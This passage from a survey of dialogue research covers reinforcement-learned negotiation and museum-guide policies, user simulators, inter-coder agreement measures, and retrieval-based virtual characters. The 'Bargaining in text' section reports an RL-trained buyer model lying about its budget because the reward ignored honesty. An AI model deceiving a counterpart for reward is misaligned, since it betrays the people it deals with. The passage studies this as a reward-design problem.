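The agents can offer an option, argue for it, or propose trading Thai food for Sunday, which gives each of them 200 points. To produce varied conversations, Georgila wrote negotiators that sometimes acted against their own interests, and generated four sets of 50,000 conversations between them. Policies trained on these sets then faced more rational versions of the same negotiators. With strong arguments, Agent 1's policies averaged about 214 points and their opponent 164 or 165. With weak arguments, they averaged 192 to 198 points and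 their opponent 196 to 199.

The strong policies learned to persuade only in the sense that Georgila had programmed. A counter recorded the arguments for each option, and once it reached three, the opponent was ready to give way, but only if the arguments were strong. She chose the threshold by trial and error. She also wrote the opponents to accept most trades. When she made them less willing, the strong policies did better and weak policies facing strong opponents did worse, so the scores depend heavily on how she built the opponent.

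The party policies worked only for the preferences in the table. In 2015, Alexandros Papangelis and Georgila extended the approach to four issues and summarized the state without such details. Xiao and Georgila (2018) reported in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Methodologies in Two-Party and Three-Party Negotiation Dialogue* that the 2015 policies also performed well with preferences not seen in training.

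Xiao and Georgila used a similar summary for a cooperative task in which two or three agents furnish a room with a table, a chair and a couch, each in one of three colors. Each agent has private preferences, assigned at random for each conversation. For example, a blue couch might be worth one point to an agent, and three more if there is also a blue chair. The agents try to maximize their combined points. The state records facts such as whether there is a proposal to answer and whether the agent has more preferences to reveal. Hand-written rules turn a chosen move such as "propose" into a specific proposal. The learner receives a reward of 5 for reaching a solution, 1.5 for accepting the best item it knows of and 0.5 for revealing a preference, and loses 0.2 for each move.

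They tested the policies with 30% of moves misunderstood, to imitate errors in speech recognition and interpretation:

| Participants | Best solution found | Average moves |
|---|---|---|
| One learner, one simulated user | 85.6% | 31.0 |
| Two learners trained together | 82.0% | 25.9 |
| Two simulated users | 84.8% | 31.0 |
| One learner, two simulated users | 69.8% | 58.2 |
| Three learners trained together | 67.5% | 52.4 |
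| Three simulated users | 69.6% | 57.8 |

Learning did little to improve the solutions. Two simulated users following hand-written rules did about as well as any pair that included a learner, though agents trained together finished in fewer moves. This is a reasonable result for learners that started without a strategy, but it does not show that learning beats careful rule-writing on a task of this size.

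### The museum guides

The group also applied reinforcement learning to characters the public was already using. Ada and Grace were virtual guides who answered visitors' questions at the Museum of Science in Boston. When the system could not find a good answer, the guides could ask the visitor to rephrase, suggest a question, or recommend another exhibit. In *Reinforcement Learning of Question-Answering Dialogue Policies for Virtual Museum Guides* (2012), Misu, Georgila and colleagues trained a policy to choose among these options and the candidate answers.

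They built their simulated visitor from records of 1,178 real sessions. It was a child 51% of the time, had a limited stock of questions, and could rephrase a question, move on to another or give up. A child rephrased 54% of the time when asked to. For each question, the simulation played a real visitor's recording into the speech recognizers, so the recognition errors were real.

The reward was less obvious than in a negotiation, because a museum visitor has no single task to complete. Five people rated ten short conversations, and Misu and colleagues used regression to turn the ratings into points. The system gained 23.2 points for a correct answer, lost 12.2 for a wrong answer to a reasonable question, and lost 16.9 if the visitor gave up.

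Over 10,000 simulated sessions, the learned policy averaged 60.9 points and the policy installed at the museum averaged 24.8. A simple hand-written policy scored 51.6. It looked up an answer for each of three recognizers, tuned to children, men and women, and used the highest-scoring answer. Without any learning, it achieved about three quarters of the learned policy's improvement over the installed policy.

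A second reward function also included recent failures to answer, and the learned policy again scored highest, with 73.6 points against 55.5 for the hand-written alternative and 39.4 for the installed policy. This function had 16 separate values, which is many to estimate from so few ratings, and some of them look unstable. For example, suggesting a question in response to nonsense earned 43.4 points the first time but lost 33.1 after another recent failure.

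### Who checked the policies with people

None of these studies tested its learned policy with people. The museum study came closest, because its reward was based on recordings of real visitors and on human ratings, but both the training and the comparison took place in simulation. The two agents dividing fruit, the party planners and the furniture negotiators interacted only with other programs. Singh, Litman and colleagues had trained their information system, NJFun, with human users a decade earlier, but it learned only how much initiative to give the user and whether to confirm what the user had said.

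Misu and colleagues acknowledged that using the same simulated visitor for training and testing might favor the learned policy. They argued that the simulation was random and relied mostly on general statistics, so the policy was unlikely to meet the same sequences again. That is a fair answer to the worry that the policy memorized its training conversations, but if the simulation is wrong about visitors, the same mistake would affect both training and testing. The researchers planned to install the policy in the museum and called this the most important next step.

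Georgila and colleagues likewise planned to test with people, especially people whose behavior changes during a negotiation. They left open whether human data would still be necessary to make the policies realistic. Xiao and Georgila partly answered this by pairing policies trained with one kind of partner with policies trained with another. The agents still found the best solution 83% to 86% of the time. This makes it unlikely that a policy depended on the behavior of one partner, but every partner was a cooperative program with the same set of moves.

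The timing of rewards can make learning difficult even when the partner is adequate. In *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Party Trading Dialog Policies* (2016), Hiraoka, Georgila and colleagues trained an agent to swap fruit with up to three others, with a 500-point bonus for holding one of each kind. Rewarding the agent only at the end made learning very difficult, so they also tried rewarding each improvement as it happened. A swap that completed the set and raised an agent's holdings from 100 points to 500 would earn about 400 immediately. This change makes the best policy easier to find without altering it. With this reward and a neural network, the agent matched or beat two strong hand-written strategies. The researchers concluded, however, that even simple trading took a lot of experimentation.

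In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of simulated user in training affects which assistant people prefer. They trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks and chose between the assistants' replies. They preferred the assistant trained against a language model told to play a user over the untrained original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained against a model fine-tuned on real users' messages 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model to play the user helped significantly only when that model was fine-tuned.

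In their cross-tests, the two trained assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing user, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100, but 72.9 and 82.5 with the fine-tuned user. The tests revealed one assistant's weakness only when the simulated user was modeled on real people. None of the furniture negotiators were modeled that way.

### Bargaining in text

Language models have removed much of the work of designing states. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from another model. The buyer's state is the full text of the conversation, plus the product description, the list price and a private budget, so nobody had to choose features by hand, as Georgila did with 1,680 features for the party task. The buyer writes its own sentences but must also label each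 turn with one of five formal moves, such as an offer at a stated price.

The reward is the share of the available savings that the buyer captures. If its budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 earns (50 − 35) / (50 − 30) = 0.75. Ending without a deal earns nothing, and offering more than the budget loses a full point. On products it had not seen in training, the trained buyer averaged 0.77. The best untrained model in the comparison, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, averaged 0.40. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer's score fell to 0.41, still more than twice GPT-5.4's score as a buyer. The trained buyer also closed fewer deals than GPT-5.4, 75% compared with 91%.

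Designers still choose the partner that a system learns with. Liu and colleagues blocked any reply in which the seller went below its cost, because the buyer could otherwise have learned to exploit concessions that no sensible seller would make. They tested the buyer against language models acting as begging, insulting and stubborn sellers. *MIMESIS* (2026), a method for training assistants, uses a simulated user that is learned in advance and then kept fixed, so it does not adapt as Georgila's second agent did.

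The choice of reward matters just as much when the policy can say anything. In one example, the trained buyer had $56 to spend, opened at $10, and told the seller it could go no higher than $30. They agreed on $30. The buyer's claim was false, and it helped the buyer earn a higher reward. The reward depended only on the price, the budget and the format of the reply, so a designer who wanted an honest negotiator would have to make honesty part of the reward.

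## Annotating dialogue and evaluating dialogue systems

Much of the group's evidence depends on labels that people assigned to conversations by hand. Five people's ratings set the reward for the museum guides, and coders decided where each transaction unit in the robot dialogues began and ended. Artstein has studied when researchers can trust such labels. There is usually no answer key, so several people label the same material independently and researchers measure how much they agree. High agreement suggests that the written instructions lead different people to the same result, but it does not prove the labels correct, because coders can make the same mistake.

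### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of items that get the same label from both coders, but it is misleading when one label is very common. Suppose two coders sort 100 utterances from a robot dialogue into commands and everything else:

| | Coder B: command | Coder B: other |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: command | 85 | 5 |
| Coder A: other | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 utterances. But each coder uses "command" 90 times, so if they had handed out their labels at random, both would have said "command" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "other" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

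```
kappa  =  (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)
       =  (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82)
       =  0.44
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. The score is low here because coder B agreed on only five of the ten utterances that coder A labeled "other", the rare label. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) defend this result against critics who find it paradoxical. Two people who labeled nearly everything a command without reading it would also agree most of the time, so evidence that coders can tell the labels apart has to come from the rare one.

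Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It estimates chance disagreement from all the coders' labels pooled together, whereas kappa uses how often each coder chose each label. In the example this makes almost no difference, and alpha is 0.45. More importantly, alpha lets researchers set a distance between each pair of labels, so that some disagreements count more than others.

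Artstein and Poesio argued that weighted coefficients suit many dialogue tasks better than plain kappa, which treats all disagreements alike. Confusing an acceptance with a rejection, for example, is a worse error than confusing two kinds of question. In one of their experiments, 18 coders marked what pronouns and other expressions referred to. Two coders might agree that "it" meant a certain railway engine but link it to different earlier mentions of that engine. One remedy is to use the whole chain of mentions as the label, but hardly any coder found every mention, so the chains rarely matched exactly. With these labels, an unweighted coefficient fell from 0.63 to 0.48, while alpha, with partial credit for overlapping chains, rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

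The cost is that the result depends on the distance the researcher picks. In a second experiment, coders marked the stretch of text that a word like "that" referred to, as in "and that takes another 2 hours". They broadly agreed on the area but not on where it began. Artstein and Poesio calculated alpha for the same markings in several ways:

| What they compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| The set of words marked | 0.45 to 0.55 |
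| Position of the first word in the whole dialogue | 0.998 |
| Position of the first word relative to "that" | 0.167 |

The second figure is nearly perfect because everyone marked text close to the pronoun, and nearby positions look almost identical on the scale of a whole dialogue. The third is poor because coders who always marked a point at a fixed distance before "that" would have done nearly as well. Each calculation is correct, but they measure different things, so a weighted alpha means little unless the researcher also states the distance measure.

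Artstein and Poesio suggest an agreement threshold of 0.8 for researchers who need one. They doubt that a single cutoff suits every purpose, since some useful collections of annotated discourse had agreement of only about 0.7.

### Using disagreement to explore the data

Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, argued that researchers should use agreement studies to find patterns in their data, not merely to accept or reject a set of labels. In his main example, four people rated the coherence of a virtual character's replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.786, close to the usual threshold. The character answered directly when the program had enough confidence in its interpretation of the question, and evasively otherwise. Alpha was 0.794 for the direct answers but 0.097 for the evasions, barely better than chance. Evasions made up about half the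 data.

The overall figure stayed high because the raters agreed that evasions were generally less coherent than direct answers. Artstein compares this to guessing the weights of elephants and mice. Two people could agree almost perfectly overall without being able to tell a heavy elephant from a light one. The ratings therefore show that direct answers are more coherent than evasions, but not that one evasion is more coherent than another.

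Agreement also varies among raters. When five people judged sentences produced by a language-generation program, their agreement (alpha) was 0.708 for the whole group but ranged from 0.593 to 0.801 for pairs of raters. One rater tended to disagree with the rest.

The scheme for multi-floor dialogue went through two rounds of testing. Traum and colleagues first had up to five coders label three dialogues with 482 utterances. They then revised the manual several times and had six coders label one more dialogue, with 314 utterances. These are the alphas:

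| Label | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Which earlier utterance this one relates to | 0.72–0.82 | 0.78 |
| Type of relation | 0.77–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Transaction unit | 0.48–0.70 | 0.93 |

Agreement on transaction units improved after Traum and colleagues used coders' disagreements to revise the manual. Coders had been unsure how many instructions belonged to one unit, so under the revised manual, further instructions continued a unit only until the Dialogue Manager began acting on it. Much of the disagreement left in the second test came from instructions that the Dialogue Manager had passed on in pieces. The second piece both continued the first and translated a new instruction, but the manual allowed only one relation. Traum and colleagues told coders to mark the more important relation, but did not test that change.

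Agreement is well above 0.8 on relation types and just below it on earlier utterances. The 0.93 for units is not directly comparable with either figure, because it uses a distance that gives partial credit when two coders' units overlap. All the second-round figures come from a single dialogue. The alpha for relation types also depends mostly on the common relations. In the 60 annotated dialogues, translations and reports that an action was done or under way made up 69% of all relations, while the robot's side said only 11 times that it could not do something. Coders could have confused "can't" with "will try" without changing the alpha much, so by Artstein's standard the rare relations need separate agreement figures.

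The group also used these labels to train software, but agreement between annotators is a less certain guide to how well labels work for that purpose. In simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta, programs learned well from inconsistent labels when the errors were random, and badly from more consistent labels when the errors followed a pattern. Artstein replies that the errors were artificial, so the simulations showed that this could happen but not that it does in real annotation.

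### Characters that answer from a stock of replies

The evasive character belongs to a family of systems in which writers or interviewers prepare a set of replies, and a program picks one for each question instead of composing its own. Sergeant Blackwell, a wisecracking virtual soldier, answered visitors at a New York design museum in 2006 and 2007 from a set of 96 replies. Ada and Grace, the museum guides in Boston, work the same way. In New Dimensions in Testimony, the replies are video recordings of Pinchas Gutter, a Holocaust survivor, so that people can ask him questions when he is not present, and eventually after his death.

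The program that picks the replies is NPCEditor, by Leuski and Traum. Matching words directly would often fail, because a good answer to "How old are you?" may share no words with the question. Leuski's method, the cross-language relevance model, treats questions and answers as if they were in two languages and learns from linked examples which words in one go with which words in the other. It first predicts the words that a good answer should contain:

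```
P(w | Q)  =  Σ P(Q | Qs) · P(w | As)  /  Σ P(Q | Qs)
```

Here Q is the new question, w is a word that might occur in the answer, and the sums run over all training pairs of a question Qs and its answer As. P(Q | Qs) is high when the new question uses the same words as the training question. The program reserves a little probability for words a training question lacks, so one unfamiliar word does not rule that training question out.

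Suppose there are only two training pairs, and the new question fits the first four times as well as the second. The first pair then gets a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. If "born" makes up 10% of the first answer and 5% of the second, its predicted share is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%. The program does this for every word and then ranks each stored reply A by how far its words depart from the prediction:

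```
D(A)  =  Σ P(w | Q) · log( P(w | Q) / P(w | A) )
```

The reply with the smallest D is the best match. If even that D is too large, the character declines to answer directly. For example, when asked whether he likes Thanksgiving, Blackwell says, "You might want to put that one to a real human."

Developers must choose a threshold for when a character answers directly and when it evades. A lenient threshold produces more wrong answers, and a strict one makes the character evade questions it could have answered. For each threshold, Artstein's error return plots show the percentage of questions that get a wrong answer against the percentage that get no direct answer. Suppose a character faces 100 questions. With no threshold, it answers 75 correctly and 25 wrongly. With a strict threshold, it answers 65 correctly and 12 wrongly, and evades 23. The strict setting avoids 13 errors but loses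 10 good answers. A single accuracy figure would favor the first setting, although visitors might well prefer the second. A program whose entire curve is below another's makes fewer errors at any rate of evasion. If the curves cross, the better program depends on how much evasion the designers will accept.

The plots also don't require anyone to grade evasions, which Artstein's raters could not do reliably. Someone still has to judge which questions the character should be able to answer, and that can be difficult. In a study Artstein describes, three annotators matched questions for a character in a tactical questioning exercise to the available dialogue moves. On 39% of the questions, one annotator disagreed with the other two about whether any move fitted, and alpha for that decision was 0.383. A larger set of moves covered more questions but did not make it any clearer which questions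 fitted.

Traum, Georgila, Artstein and Leuski published the first evaluation of the automated survivor system in 2015, in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction*. The system chose from fewer than 2,000 recorded statements and found an appropriate direct reply to 60% to 66% of what users said. It gave a wrong reply to 10% to 16%, and an indirect or off-topic reply to the rest. The best speech recognizer got 5% of the words wrong using a general-purpose model of English, compared with 19% for models built for this domain. The researchers judged these results good enough for a natural and fairly open-ended conversation. Even so, between one in eight and one in five of the direct replies were wrong, and a visitor may not realize that a survivor's sincere answer was to a different question.

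An average error rate for speech recognition can also hide differences between speakers. In a 2022 study, Tadimeti, Georgila and Traum tested several ready-made recognizers on the speech of people talking to dialogue systems. According to the abstract in the institute's *Publications*, the recognizers did worse on non-American accents than on General American, by about 2 to 12 percentage points depending on the recognizer.

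### Comparisons with language models

The group has repeatedly tested its relevance models against neural networks. In 2022, Ada Tur and Traum used about 2,000 examples to train a relevance model and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to interpret instructions to a robot. The relevance model got 79% right and GPT-2 got 8%. The models made somewhat different kinds of errors, so Tur and Traum also looked into combining the two models.

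In 2023, Pal, Leuski and Traum compared a relevance model with three systems based on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on two collections of about 10,000 utterances. The relevance model was better at learning which answers go with which questions, while BERT did better when it matched a new question to an old one, whose answer the system could then reuse. BERT is good at recognizing sentences with similar meanings, but a question and its answer usually mean different things.

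Both comparisons gave the neural models little data and a fixed set of correct outputs. *Beyond Simple Personas* (Pal and Traum, 2025) tested a larger model, GPT-4o, on composing replies, which is what such models do best. GPT-4o played Sergeant Blackwell in three ways. In one, its instructions included a written summary of his character. In another, they included a list of facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In the third, the system looked up the three training questions most similar to the user's and gave the model their answers. The paper compared all three versions with NPCEditor, which was trained on 1,451 questions. The test set had 397 questions.

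| System | Relevance (out of 5) | In character (out of 5) | Factual support (0–1) | Seconds until reply starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with list of facts | 4.53 | 3.65 | 0.732 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o with summary | 4.46 | 3.85 | 0.536 | 3.45 |
| GPT-4o with similar answers | 4.35 | 3.94 | 0.363 | 0.38 |
| NPCEditor | 3.46 | 4.18 | not scored | 0.01 |

Factual support measures whether the character's known lines back up what the reply says. Pal and Traum did not score NPCEditor on it because NPCEditor can only repeat those lines. In a second test, which used Ada and Grace with 230 training questions and 192 test questions, the systems ranked in the same order on all three quality measures.

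GPT-4o gave more relevant replies, but it also made things up. When asked about Thanksgiving, the version with similar answers said the food was pretty good, and the one with a summary talked about people it had lost. The version with a list of facts deflected the question, as NPCEditor did. But a list of three-part facts doesn't preserve jokes. When asked which twin is older, NPCEditor gave a scripted exchange in which Grace's program finished twenty minutes earlier, while the version with a list of facts said it did not have that information.

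A dialogue system can invent a fondness for Thanksgiving food for a fictional sergeant with little harm. But making a recorded survivor appear to say something he never said would undermine the reason for recording him. For survivors, a system that chooses among recordings therefore has an advantage even over a more fluent one.

The relevance scores should be treated with some caution because Google's Gemini model assigned them, along with the scores for staying in character, without human raters. NPCEditor evades questions when it has no good match, and human raters have been unable to grade evasions consistently, so it's unclear how reliable a model's grades for them are. Pal and Traum also tested only single replies, so they did not establish whether GPT-4o would stay in character over a long conversation.

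In the group's most recent comparison, on separating conversations mixed together in one stream, Pal and colleagues found that GPT-4o did poorly without fine-tuning and reported an F1 score of 45.3% for whole conversations. This score understates performance because one misplaced message makes a whole conversation count as wrong. People also find the task hard. *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (2018) reports that when annotators separated conversations in a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system, their agreement on exact conversations was only 49.5% on the test portion. This is a rough comparison, since other streams may be easier or harder.

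Results depend heavily on the choice of model and instructions. *APO-DD* (2026), which proposes a way to automate the refinement of instructions, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro substantially outperformed conventional methods for this task with instructions that Takada and Mori (2026) had refined by hand. GPT-4o's poor result therefore doesn't reflect a limit of language models in general. All the models in the group's comparisons are well behind those of late 2026, and relevance models probably wouldn't keep the lead they had over GPT-2 and BERT if the comparisons were rerun with newer models. Even against stronger models, NPCEditor would still have the advantages that it can say only what its authors approved and that it replies almost instantly.

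### Predicting ratings and team performance

Few of these measures record whether users were satisfied. Developers can ask users to rate their conversations, but that is slow and has to be repeated after every change to the system. Georgila has worked on predicting the ratings instead. A program learns from conversations that users have already rated, then estimates how users would rate new ones. The museum guides' reward came from a small version of this method, based on ten conversations.

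In a 2022 paper, Georgila compared ways of making the prediction. Gaussian process regression, which can fit curved relationships and estimates how uncertain its predictions are, often gave modest but statistically significant gains over another strong method, and larger gains over a straight-line fit. More training data generally increased the advantage but sometimes caused the model to fit random quirks in the data. Using every available feature gave the best results.

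Some of those features require people to annotate the conversations first, which defeats much of the purpose. At SIGDIAL in 2024, Georgila therefore compared simple features that apply to any task-oriented system, such as conversation length and speech recognition error rate, with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent text. For most kinds of rating, embeddings predicted better than the simple features, and the two together predicted best. Newer and larger embedding models were not always better.

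A program that predicts ratings well has the same limits as the raters. If users rate a character highly because it is charming, the program will learn to give charming characters high ratings, whether or not their answers are right.

Team performance offers a more objective target. *Publications by David Traum* lists a 2024 study of team effectiveness through dialogue analysis and a 2025 successor, *Can Dialogue Features Help Predict Team Performance?*, both by Georgila, Gordon and colleagues and presented at a conference on military training and simulation. These studies use dialogue to evaluate the team rather than evaluating the dialogue itself. With a reliable prediction, an instructor could learn that a team was struggling before the exercise ended. The instructor would not know from the prediction alone what to change, because a team might talk more because it is in trouble, and telling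 it to talk less would not help.
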